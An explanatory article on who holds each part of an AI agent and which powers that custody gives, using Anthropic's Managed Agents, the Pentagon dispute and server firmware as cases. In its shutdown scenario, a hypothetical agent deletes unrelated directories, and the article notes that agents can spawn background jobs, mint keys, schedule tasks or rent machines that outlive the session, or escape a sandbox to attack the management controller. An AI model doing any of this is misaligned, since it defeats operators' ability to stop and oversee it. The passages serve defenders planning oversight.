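# Where AI agents run: physical custody as a means of control and oversight

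## The parts of an AI agent and where each can run

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, such as a shell, a web browser or other software, to carry out a task. An agent repairing a program, for example, reads the error message, opens the files that look relevant, edits one of them, runs the tests, reads the result and repeats the process, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Each step happens on a machine that somebody possesses. The holder may be the operator (the person or organisation that sets the agent to work), a cloud company that rents out computers, or the provider (the company that develops the model or serves it to others over a network).

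Physical custody means possession of the machines on which some part of an agent runs. Organisations with secrets to protect have long kept servers on their own premises, on the view that whoever has a machine can inspect it, alter it or unplug it. Custody of one machine may not give the same control over an agent, because an agent often runs on several. Its commands may run on a computer in the operator's basement while the model that chose them runs in a distant data centre, under another company's terms. The operator then has some control, but how much depends on which parts of the agent run in the basement.

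### The parts

For questions of custody, an agent has six parts: the model, the harness, the sandbox, the credentials, the session history and the hardware that runs or stores the other five.

The model is a set of weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run it. A model takes in text or images and gives back text. It can only output requests for actions, such as opening a file or sending an email, in a format that other software recognises. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers or those of cloud partners and charge for each call to the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

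The harness is the software that calls the model, keeps the session history and passes the model's requests to tools. On each turn it assembles the model's input from the standing instructions, the task and the session history. Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) points out that a harness encodes assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these go stale as models improve. An operator that takes over a harness must therefore also maintain it.

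The sandbox is a restricted environment where the agent's commands and code run. If the agent deletes a directory, the deletion happens there. The credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent into other systems, such as a company's code server or customer database. They determine what the agent can reach outside the sandbox. A careful design keeps them out of the sandbox, because the agent's own code could read them there.

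The session history is the record of the run, which Anthropic describes as an append-only log of everything that happened, meaning that software adds entries and never rewrites old ones. An investigator depends on this log when, for example, an agent works alone for an hour and does something surprising. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* asks whether the operator can reconstruct every step in such a case.

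Hardware is the only part that anyone can physically hold, but it is easily overlooked because "self-hosting" usually refers to software. An operator that self-hosts a sandbox may run it in a rented cloud account, on another company's machine. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, which introduced sandboxes that customers run themselves, listed Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel as companies that could supply the machines. In such a case, the customer configures the sandbox, Anthropic runs the harness, and a third company has physical custody of the sandbox. "Self-hosted" is therefore an incomplete description unless it is clear which parts are self-hosted and whose machines they run on.

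### Five powers

Control over an agent comes apart into at least five powers, and different people can have them at the same time.

Seeing what an agent does means reading its commands, the files it opens and the text that goes to and from the model. Changing it means altering its weights, instructions, tools or the material it works from. Stopping it means ending a run or preventing the next one. Denying it to others means preventing its use by, for example, a competitor or a customer who has broken the terms. The last power is keeping it running when the provider, the cloud company or a government wants it to stop.

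Holding one of the several machines an agent depends on usually gives some power to stop it, but almost never the power to keep it running. An agent needs all of its parts to work, so whoever holds any one of them can usually halt it. The operator can shut down the sandbox, the provider can refuse the next call, and an administrator can revoke a password. To keep the agent running when others want it stopped, an operator needs every part at once, or a substitute ready for each part that somebody might withdraw.

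Whoever holds the sandbox can watch its raw files, processes and network traffic, including data the model never reads. The model's provider sees only the text that the harness sends. Neither can reconstruct what the other sees from its own view.

### Five arrangements

Most of the ways companies now run agents fit one of five arrangements. The table shows who usually holds each part. "Operator" in the hardware column includes cases where the operator rents the machine and a cloud company has physical custody.

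| Arrangement | Weights | Harness | Sandbox | Credentials | Session history | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything hosted | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider, on the operator's behalf | Provider | Provider or its cloud company |
| Own sandbox, hosted harness and model | Provider | Provider | Operator | Mostly provider; operator for keys it supplies at the sandbox | Provider; operator can keep what passes through its sandbox | Operator for the sandbox, provider for the rest |
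| Own harness and sandbox, hosted model | Provider | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator; provider receives the part that each call carries | Operator, except for the model |
| Open weights, everything local | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Closed weights on the customer's machines | Developer's property, on the operator's hardware | Operator or developer, by agreement | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |

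Only when the weights are open and everything runs locally can the operator hold all six parts and have a good claim to the power to keep the agent running regardless of what anyone else wants. A developer that puts closed weights on a customer's machines hands over its most valuable asset and relies on technical protection to keep the customer from reading it.

Several large firms sell the fully hosted arrangement. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a managed sandbox that works with Google's own harness, Antigravity, and OpenAI's *Agents API* offers cloud agents on a managed version of its Codex harness. The arrangement with an operator's own sandbox is also common, and its sellers are fairly open about its limits. *Team Pools*, from the coding-tool maker Cursor, warns that workers on a customer's infrastructure "do not move the agent loop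 out of Cursor's cloud". *Managed self-hosting*, from Warp, another coding-tool maker, explains that copies of the code repository stay with the customer, but prompts and transcripts can contain pieces of the code.

### One service in three versions

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for long-running agents, went through three of these arrangements within eight months. It is a convenient case to study because the model and most of the programming interface stayed the same while custody of the other parts changed.

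When Anthropic launched the service in April 2026, every part of it ran on Anthropic's infrastructure. In *Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic promised customers that it would handle sandboxing, authentication and the running of tools. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* explains that the operator defines an agent (a model, its instructions and its tools), chooses an environment and starts a session. The operator can then send further messages to steer the agent, interrupt it, fetch the full history of events or delete the session. It does all this through requests to Anthropic's servers, which store the conversation, the state of the sandbox and the agent's output, so it can see, change or stop what the agent does only as long as Anthropic answers those requests.

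In May Anthropic let customers supply the sandbox. Its *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains that when an operator starts a session, Anthropic places it in a queue as a work item. A program on the operator's machine, the worker, polls the queue and claims the item. Claude runs on Anthropic's side and requests tool calls, and the worker executes each one locally and posts the result back. The worker needs only outgoing connections, so the operator does not have to open its network to incoming ones. If no worker is connected, the session waits, so an operator can hold up its agent by switching the worker off.

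When the sandbox moves to the operator, Anthropic's *Security model* makes the operator responsible for hardening it, restricting its network access, guarding its keys and isolating its tools from one another. Anthropic does not inspect the sandbox image, could not detect malicious software built into it, and cannot see what the worker does with session content after delivery. Whoever controls the sandbox can also influence the agent through what it reads, without changing the model. The same document describes a store of saved notes, or "memory", that an agent can use and the operator can mark as read-only. Anthropic's servers then refuse changes to the original, but other programs in the sandbox can still alter the local copy, and later tool calls in that session will read the altered text.

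On 12 November 2026 Anthropic opened a private beta in which the operator also runs the rest of the service, except the model. According to Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026), the operator now runs the workers, a database for session history, and the server that contains the harness. The operator can send model requests directly to Anthropic, to Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry, or to its own gateway, a relay that forwards requests to a model. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* that Claude itself still runs outside the customer's network.

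Credentials can now stay in the operator's own secrets manager. When the agent contacts a protected service, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the key to the request, so code in the sandbox never has it. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic offers this protection only for supported programming interfaces and for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to software. For any other service, an operator should check that the proxy works before relying on it.

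Self-hosting of this kind means more work and fewer features. *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists what the self-run version lacks, including scheduled runs, file storage through Anthropic's Files API and ready-made skills for office documents. Operators cannot carry over existing agents or sessions. Cornelißen also repeats a warning from Anthropic's documentation that the agent's shell is a real shell with the worker's permissions, so only the container or virtual machine around it provides isolation. An operator that holds the machines also has to secure the servers, install updates and watch for odd usage, which Anthropic used to do. If it does this badly, custody may leave it less safe than before.

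### A failed build and a file of customer records

The difference between the three versions is easiest to see in a single task. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to repair failed builds (a build is the automated job that compiles a program and runs its tests). One night a test of the billing code fails, and the retailer's system starts a session and instructs the agent to find out why. The harness sends the model this instruction and a list of available tools. The model returns a request to print the end of the build log. The sandbox runs the command and returns the output, which mentions a data file that the test could not read. The model then requests the file, and the sandbox returns its first few hundred lines.

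Months earlier, a developer had filled that file with real customer records. The model finds a badly formatted date in one record, corrects the code that reads dates, runs the tests again and sends the fix to the company's code server. There is no attacker, and the agent stays within its permissions. The table shows what has left the retailer's building by morning.

| Item | Everything hosted (April) | Own sandbox (May) | Self-hosted service (November) |
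|---|---|---|---|
| Code files that the agent never opens | Leave, because the sandbox needs a copy of the repository | Stay | Stay |
| Customer records that the agent reads | Leave with the rest of the file | The lines it reads leave, as a tool result | The lines it reads leave, inside calls to the model |
| Records further down the file, which it does not read | Leave | Stay | Stay |
| Commands and their output | Already on Anthropic's side | Leave | Leave |
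| Key to the code server | Anthropic holds it | Anthropic holds it, unless the operator supplies it at the sandbox | Stays |
| Stored session history | With Anthropic until the operator deletes it | With Anthropic until the operator deletes it | In the operator's own database |
| Identifiers of session, agent and environment | Already on Anthropic's side | Already on Anthropic's side | Go out with each call to the Claude API |

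The customer records leave in every version because the model runs elsewhere and can only work on text that reaches it. This constraint has little to do with Anthropic's choices. Anthropic states that in the May version, tool inputs and outputs still flow to its side so that the model can receive results and determine the next step. Le Monde Informatique's *Anthropic ouvre l'auto-hébergement de Claude Managed Agents* (2026) concludes from the documentation that in the November version, each model call also sends the provider the conversation history it needs, along with tool inputs and results.

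The November version sends the records out more often than the May version does. In the May version, the worker posts the lines once to Anthropic, which hosts the harness and reuses them. In the November version, the harness runs in the retailer's building and has to send the history out again on every call, because the model retains nothing between calls. Unless the harness trims the history, the customers' addresses go out with each later request until the session ends. In return, the retailer keeps the lasting copy of the log in its own database.

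Some accounts of the May version overstated what stays on the user's infrastructure. Red Hat, which tested it with the open-source sandbox OpenShell, told readers that their data, files and execution results would stay on their own infrastructure. Files at rest do stay there, but by Red Hat's own description of the procedure, the worker posts results back to Anthropic. Red Hat also wrote that only "sanitized results" return, but the controls it describes govern which files, system calls and network addresses a program may reach. They don't block the contents of files the agent has permission to read.

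A list of permitted hosts would not have helped the retailer either. Such a list limits where an agent can go but does not affect what reaches the model (Vonk, 2026, *Self-hosted Managed Agents*). An operator that holds the sandbox can decide which directories the agent sees, and Anthropic advises operators to mount only those that the tools require. An operator with its own gateway could also strip personal data from outgoing requests, at the risk of removing what the model needs for the repair. These controls come with custody of the sandbox and the harness, and they only work on data that has not yet been sent.

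When the Claude API is the provider, the operator's server attaches three identifiers to every model call, one each for the session, the agent and the environment. Anthropic's announcement of the November version does not mention them, but Vonk and Cornelißen each found them in the company's documentation on data and access. Vonk adds that they contain no names or content, that they encode when the server created them, and that the operator cannot disable them. Calls to other providers do not include them. The identifiers let Anthropic attribute usage to a particular session and so recognise hundreds of separate calls as the work of one agent. They contain little information compared with the customer records in the same request, but without them Anthropic would have to work out which calls came from the same agent.

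Custody of the harness also doesn't determine which model answers. By default, if one of Anthropic's safety filters declines a request made through the Claude API, another Claude model of Anthropic's choosing may reply, possibly a weaker one. According to Vonk, the operator gets no notice of the switch and discovers it only by reading the session afterwards. The operator can turn the substitution off with one line of configuration. An operator that doesn't know about this setting could spend an evening looking for a fault in its own harness when the cause was Anthropic's decision.

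All of this rests on Anthropic's description of its own software. Vonk did not run the beta and says he could not measure what the server sends in practice. Cornelißen, also citing the documentation, reports that Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs. Possession helps here, because an operator can test much of this by recording every connection its server makes.

### What the provider keeps

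Once the customer records reach the provider, the retailer's machines no longer control what happens to them. That depends on an agreement with the provider, in this case zero data retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines this as Anthropic not storing a customer's prompts or the model's responses at rest after it has returned the response. The provider still has to hold the data in memory to process it, but promises not to keep it afterward.

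The hosted service cannot come under such an agreement, even when the operator supplies the sandbox, because storing the session is part of the service. The self-hosted service can, because the operator stores the transcripts and Anthropic sees only model calls. Moving the harness in-house therefore made the agent eligible for an agreement that Anthropic already made with customers who called the model directly, which moving the sandbox had not done.

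The promise has exceptions. Anthropic's strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, require data to be kept for 30 days, and customers with the older form of zero data retention cannot use them without express authorisation. If the retailer chooses one of these models and calls Anthropic directly, Anthropic keeps the customer records for those 30 days. If it goes through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the 30 days still apply, but the data stays in the cloud company's environment. Whatever the agreement, Anthropic also reserves the right to keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a session, and to keep what the law requires. It always keeps the results from its safety classifiers, the programs that look for misuse.

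Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule for security reasons. In CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, a trade report from September 2026, the company cites substantial evidence of attempted misuse, ranging from fraud to cyberattacks in which agents acted destructively on their own. Some cases involved business customers' stolen credentials. An attack may be visible only across many calls, and a provider that deletes each call immediately cannot review the earlier ones. Large customers objected to the rule, and Anthropic responded with a scheme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which places the safety data in cloud storage that the customer controls. MindStudio, a software vendor, writes that Anthropic keeps a right to read the data there. If that is accurate, the scheme deliberately separates custody from access, since the customer holds the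 data and the provider can still read it.

### Contract in place of custody

While Anthropic ran the harness on its own machines, it could fix a dangerous flaw without asking anyone's permission, and every customer's next session would use the corrected version. The self-hosted service puts copies of the harness on machines that Anthropic cannot access, so a flaw in one of those copies remains until the operator acts.

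According to a headline of 13 November 2026 in The New Stack, a technology news site, Anthropic attaches a time limit to this, giving customers "8 hours to act if it flags a safety risk in the software" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you*). The limit is known only from this press report, because the announcement contains no such term and Anthropic has not set out the terms in public. As Owen notes, the headline is also unclear. "Act" might mean installing an update, disabling a feature or shutting the agents down, and a "safety risk" might be an ordinary security hole or bad behaviour by the agent. It is also unclear whether there is a penalty for missing the deadline, or what it would be.

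If the report is right, the clause replaces a power that Anthropic gave up. When Anthropic held the machines, it could change the harness at any hour without anyone's cooperation. It now relies on a customer's promise to make the change, which is less dependable because the operator needs someone awake who can read the notice and has the authority to take a production system offline. Owen doubts that a small team without an on-call rota could manage this. Eight hours is also a long time for an agent that can run commands unattended.

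How Anthropic can enforce a contract with an operator depends on which parts of the agent it controls. It admits operators to the beta one at a time through its account teams, so it knows who they are, but it cannot access their servers. It does supply the model to operators that call the Claude API directly, and it could enforce the contract by cutting off that supply, since a harness does nothing without a model. Operators that buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft get the model through a second company, which has its own terms.

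## Who can stop an agent, change it or cut off its user

Cutting off the supply of the model is one of several ways to halt an agent, and most of them leave something running.

| Who acts | What they do | What stops | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Closes the account | Every agent that depends on that account | Commands already running in the sandbox |
| Provider | Refuses one request | That step | The agent, which may try another route |
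| Provider | Replaces or withdraws a model | Agents set to use the old model, unless the provider redirects them | The operator's harness, with a different model behind it |
| Cloud company | Suspends a rented machine | Everything on that machine | Parts of the agent that run elsewhere |
| Operator | Ends the harness process | The loop | Programs the agent started separately, and all its keys |
| Operator | Cuts the network | Calls to a remote model and to other systems | A local model, local commands, and work under way elsewhere |
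| Administrator of another system | Revokes a key | Access with that key | The agent, with whatever other keys it has |

A change to a hosted model can be harder for an operator to notice than a closed account or a refused request, because the harness still sends its requests to the same address and gets answers in the same form. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it covertly made the model worse at some kinds of AI research. Anthropic said it could alter the prompt, apply "steering vectors" (numbers added to the model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour), or attach a small amount of extra training (quoted in Willison, 2026). It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested, and Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic withdrew the policy a day after the release.

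An operator that holds a model's weights can check for tampering by comparing the file with a stored fingerprint, a short number computed from the original file's contents. An operator using a hosted model can only repeat the same tasks from time to time and check whether the results get worse.

### Stopping a self-hosted agent

Suppose the retailer with the failed builds now runs everything itself, including an open-weight model. An administrator sees the agent deleting directories unrelated to the build. Although she has physical custody of every machine the agent runs on, she still has four things to do.

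1. **Halt the loop.** She ends the harness from outside the sandbox. A message asking the agent to stop would work only if the harness delivered it and the model complied. Many servers also run a supervisor, a program that restarts any service that dies, so she has to disable the service as well as end it. Commands that the agent launched in the background can outlive the harness. To catch those she pauses the whole container or virtual machine, which also preserves its memory and files for the investigation.

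2. **Revoke the credentials.** She does this at the systems that issued them, because deleting a key from the sandbox leaves every other copy valid. Some access tokens keep working until they expire, since the receiving system checks only a signature and a date. If the agent had permission to create keys, she also has to look for any that it made during the session.

3. **Cancel scheduled jobs.** The retailer's system starts a new session whenever a build fails, so the next failed test would bring up a fresh agent with the same instructions. The agent may also have set timed tasks of its own, on the local machine or in a cloud account.

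4. **Find work already started elsewhere.** A change that the agent sent to the code server may already be on its way to the live shop. If the agent rented a cloud machine to run its tests, that machine is still running. The session history shows which commands the agent requested, but a script can do a great deal that never appears there, so she also needs the logs of the code server, the cloud account and the firewall.

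The order of the steps depends on the situation. If the agent is damaging a live database, revoking the database key comes first, because it takes seconds and works wherever the agent is running.

Cutting power to the server only partly stops an agent. It halts the loop while the power is off and erases whatever was in memory, but the keys still work, scheduled jobs in other systems still run, and the agent may start again when the machine does. The rented machine is unaffected. A split arrangement adds another place to check. For example, an operator that supplies only the sandbox for Claude Managed Agents must also end the session on Anthropic's side, or the session could resume when a worker reconnects.

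Steps two to four happen largely on systems that other people may hold. Custody of the agent's own machines lets the administrator pause the agent quickly, but for the other steps she needs accounts with enough authority and a prepared list of what the agent can reach.

### The Pentagon's claim of a veto

The retailer's administrator could stop her agent because she had physical custody of the machines it ran on. In 2026, two American courts considered a dispute involving a developer that did not have custody of the machines running its model. The U.S. Department of War, the current administration's name for the Department of Defense, feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it had no way to do so.

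According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms for the Department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

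On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The two threats seem inconsistent, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

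The agencies then showed how quickly a customer can cut off its own access. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. The Department of War gave its own offices and contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep serving the Department for up to six months. A customer that has built a model into its systems can switch it off just as fast, but must then do without whatever those systems did.

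Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, gave the Department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also wrote that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. In a later declaration he traced this request to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions.

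Michael's other evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeal ruling at length, connects this incident to press reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor Palantir. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic could. Nobody disputed that Amodei told the Department, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

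In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, Anthropic answered what it called the "operational veto" theory. The company wrote that once the Department has deployed Claude in a classified environment, Anthropic has no access to the model, cannot see how anyone uses it, and has "no technical means to disable, alter, or influence it". It limited this claim to existing arrangements and acknowledged that it could influence its models before deployment.

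The California court treated the lack of access as undisputed, and its account of the technology refutes much of the memorandum. A deployed model is static, so it does not drift. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Department and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations. Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the scoring cannot interfere with the model. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim of a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

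Anthropic lacked three of the five powers. It could not see what the running copy did, change it or stop it. It kept the contract and the decisions about how to train the next version and whether to supply it. Its earlier training decisions also still affected the delivered copy, because developers train models to refuse certain requests and those refusals go wherever the weights go. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The refusals came from the way Anthropic had set up the model, not from a remote command. The agency could not fix the problem by itself, so Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to do so.

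### What the judges made of it

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The statute at issue defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not meet this definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Without the back door argument, Lin wrote, the government's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was "trust". The ruling left the Department free to choose another supplier.

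On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao (No. 26-1049). The statute in this case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition, which covers the risk that any person will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to, among other things, "deny" its operation.

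The result depended on how broadly the court read "manipulate" and "deny". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, sets out the majority's reading. To manipulate means to skilfully arrange, operate or control, and to deny means to decline to grant or allow. Neither requires a bad motive; the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a developer that openly trains a model to refuse certain tasks can be a supply chain risk.

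The majority could therefore rule against Anthropic without finding that a kill switch existed. According to Bot Mutiny, which quotes the opinion, the judges answered Anthropic's denial by pointing out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas had made a similar argument at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he told Anthropic's lawyer it hardly mattered whether the court looked at the current model or the one the Department would need three months later, because AI would be totally different by then. He also suggested setting the kill switch aside, since the Department would still worry that the model was unpredictable.

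Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority also relied on past incidents in which restrictions built into Claude stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the opinion's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Because these restrictions are already in the model, a refusal would require no action by Anthropic at the time, and possession of the server would not prevent it.

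Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" in light of the neighbouring terms, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also said that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

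The majority was right that holding a copy of the model gives the Department less control than Anthropic suggested. The Department controls the frozen copy, but within months it will want a newer model, and the developer decides what that model will be like. This applies to every developer of closed models, however, so it is a poor reason for excluding Anthropic in particular. A competitor that accepts "all lawful uses" also trains the next version and can make it refuse things, by design or by accident. Testing gives the Department some protection, because it can reject a new version and keep the old one for a while. Changing suppliers gives it better contract terms but leaves it just as dependent on another company's training.

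Neither ruling is final. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute, so both decisions can stand. The Department's exclusion of Claude remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree. The government's appeal in the California case was also still open in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026).

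### Three weeks without a model

Anthropic could not have switched off Claude inside the Pentagon's classified systems, but in June 2026 it switched off two hosted models for all customers worldwide on the day it received the government's order.

*Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and that researchers at Amazon used it to obtain information about how to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic contended that other capable models, including its own older Claude Opus 4.8, could have provided the same information. On 12 June the U.S. Department of Commerce used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5.

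The order did not cover American users, but Fortune (2026) reported that it did apply to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time. It therefore could not block foreign nationals alone, and could comply only by shutting out everyone.

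The government allowed Mythos 5 back for selected organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own platforms, and soon afterwards for customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, who had also lost access. An operator with its own harness, sandbox and credentials could not have called Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, even though all three would still have worked.

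The model also came back with new safeguards that Anthropic had agreed to, which blocked some cybersecurity questions and sent them to Opus 4.8. Some users then complained of weaker coding performance and of blocked questions about basic biology. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would fall back to the older model and promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work. An agent in production that had worked before the outage could therefore fail at some tasks after the model returned.

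### Continuity and the loss of a brake

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written after the California ruling, Thayer (2026) argues for continuity on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier of something mission-critical reserves control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot make plans that depend on it. A hospital or a power company could make the same complaint about an agent it relies on, and get more sympathy from most readers.

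The power to cut off a customer also helps limit misuse. A provider that hosts a model can refuse a fraudster's next request within seconds. It cannot do this to somebody who runs a copy on a private machine, and no technical arrangement can make a service uninterruptible only for the people who deserve it. Amodei justified the two prohibitions by saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not foreseen what AI makes possible. If he was right about either, there was misuse that the power to cut off a customer could help prevent.

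Anthropic had given up most of that control before the dispute began. It could not see the Department's prompts or technically enforce its own usage policy. If an office had used Claude for mass surveillance on a classified network, Anthropic might never have found out. The disputed clause depended on the Department's compliance, although Anthropic still had some influence beyond the contract because it had trained Claude to refuse some requests and controlled future versions.

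Operators that can't tolerate an outage can keep a second provider's model connected and regularly run the agent's tasks on it, since an untested substitute may fail in different ways. They can also negotiate a notice period before the provider withdraws or replaces a model. A provider will want an exception for misuse, and the parties then have to agree on who decides what counts as misuse, which is roughly the point on which Anthropic and the Department couldn't agree. Or operators can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, which keeps the model available but leaves the provider no way to stop the agent.

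How much protection an operator should have against being cut off by a vendor depends on who else can stop the operator. The case for letting a hospital run an agent without a vendor's permission is fairly strong, because the hospital answers to regulators and courts that can inspect its records, and an abrupt cut-off could hurt its patients. The case is much weaker for an anonymous customer with a stolen payment card. The Department of War answers to Congress and the courts, but secrecy limits what either can see, and on a classified network the people best placed to notice misuse work for the Department.

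## Firmware and chips: what the owner of a machine must still trust

A retailer that runs an open-weight model on its own server no longer needs a model provider's permission, but the server comes with software that other companies wrote. Much of it is firmware, which is stored in the machine's components and runs beneath the operating system. The owner usually cannot read the firmware's source code and can install only versions that the manufacturer has signed. A signature is a number that only somebody with the manufacturer's secret key can compute, and the machine checks it before accepting a new version. The owner decides who may log in and when to update, but has little say in what the firmware does.

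### From the power cable to the agent

Suppose the retailer buys a server with eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most large models). When a technician plugs it in, a small second computer on the motherboard, called the baseboard management controller, starts first. It has its own processor, memory and network connection, and it runs on standby power, so an administrator can use it remotely to switch on a server that is off or repair one that has crashed.

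After the controller powers up the main processor, the processor runs the boot firmware, often called BIOS or UEFI. This firmware prepares the memory, finds the disks and starts the operating system. The network cards, disks and GPUs start their own firmware. The operating system then loads the accelerator driver, which lets other programs use the GPUs. The harness, the sandbox and the model start last.

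| Layer | Who writes it | Who can update it | What an intruder there could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller | The server's manufacturer, often on top of a specialist firm's code | An administrator of the controller, with a signed file | Cut or restore power, watch the screen, reinstall the operating system, replace other firmware |
| Boot firmware | The manufacturer, with code from a firmware company and the processor's maker | An administrator of the server or the controller, with a signed file | Alter the operating system as it loads |
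| Device firmware | The maker of each card, disk or GPU | An administrator, usually with a signed file | Read or change what passes through the device, such as network traffic, files, or a model's weights and prompts |
| Operating system | A software company or an open-source project | The operator | Read the agent's keys and session history, and change the harness |
| Accelerator driver | The GPU's maker | The operator, with the maker's release | Read prompts and answers on their way to and from the GPU, and often take over the operating system |

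Wiping the disk and reinstalling the operating system will normally remove an intruder from the retailer's operating system. An intruder in the controller's firmware or the boot firmware survives this, because neither is stored on the disk. TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* explains that the controller works below the operating system, where security software can neither detect nor block an attack.

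Oversight of the agent is also at risk, because only software keeps the session history append-only. An intruder who controls a lower layer can change that software and rewrite the history. To guard against this, the retailer can send a copy of each entry to a second machine as the harness writes it.

### Flaws in management controllers

The American company AMI makes controller firmware called MegaRAC, which more than a dozen server manufacturers use, including HPE, Asus and ASRock (Daily Security Review, *Critical MegaRAC Bug Lets Attackers Hijack and Brick Servers*). In March 2025 Eclypsium, a firmware security company, disclosed that an attacker could get past MegaRAC's login check. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, received the maximum score of 10.0 on the standard severity scale. An intruder could then control the server remotely, install ransomware, tamper with firmware, or damage motherboard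 components so badly that they stop working (The Hacker News, 2025).

According to Eclypsium, an attacker could reach the controller over a network, through its remote management interface, or from the server itself, through its internal connection to the controller. The internal connection matters most for agents, because an agent that broke out of its sandbox and gained enough rights on the server could in principle have used it to attack the controller, even if the retailer had never connected the controller to a network. An administrator would also use the controller to cut the server's power remotely if an agent got out of control, but whoever has taken over the controller can switch the server back on.

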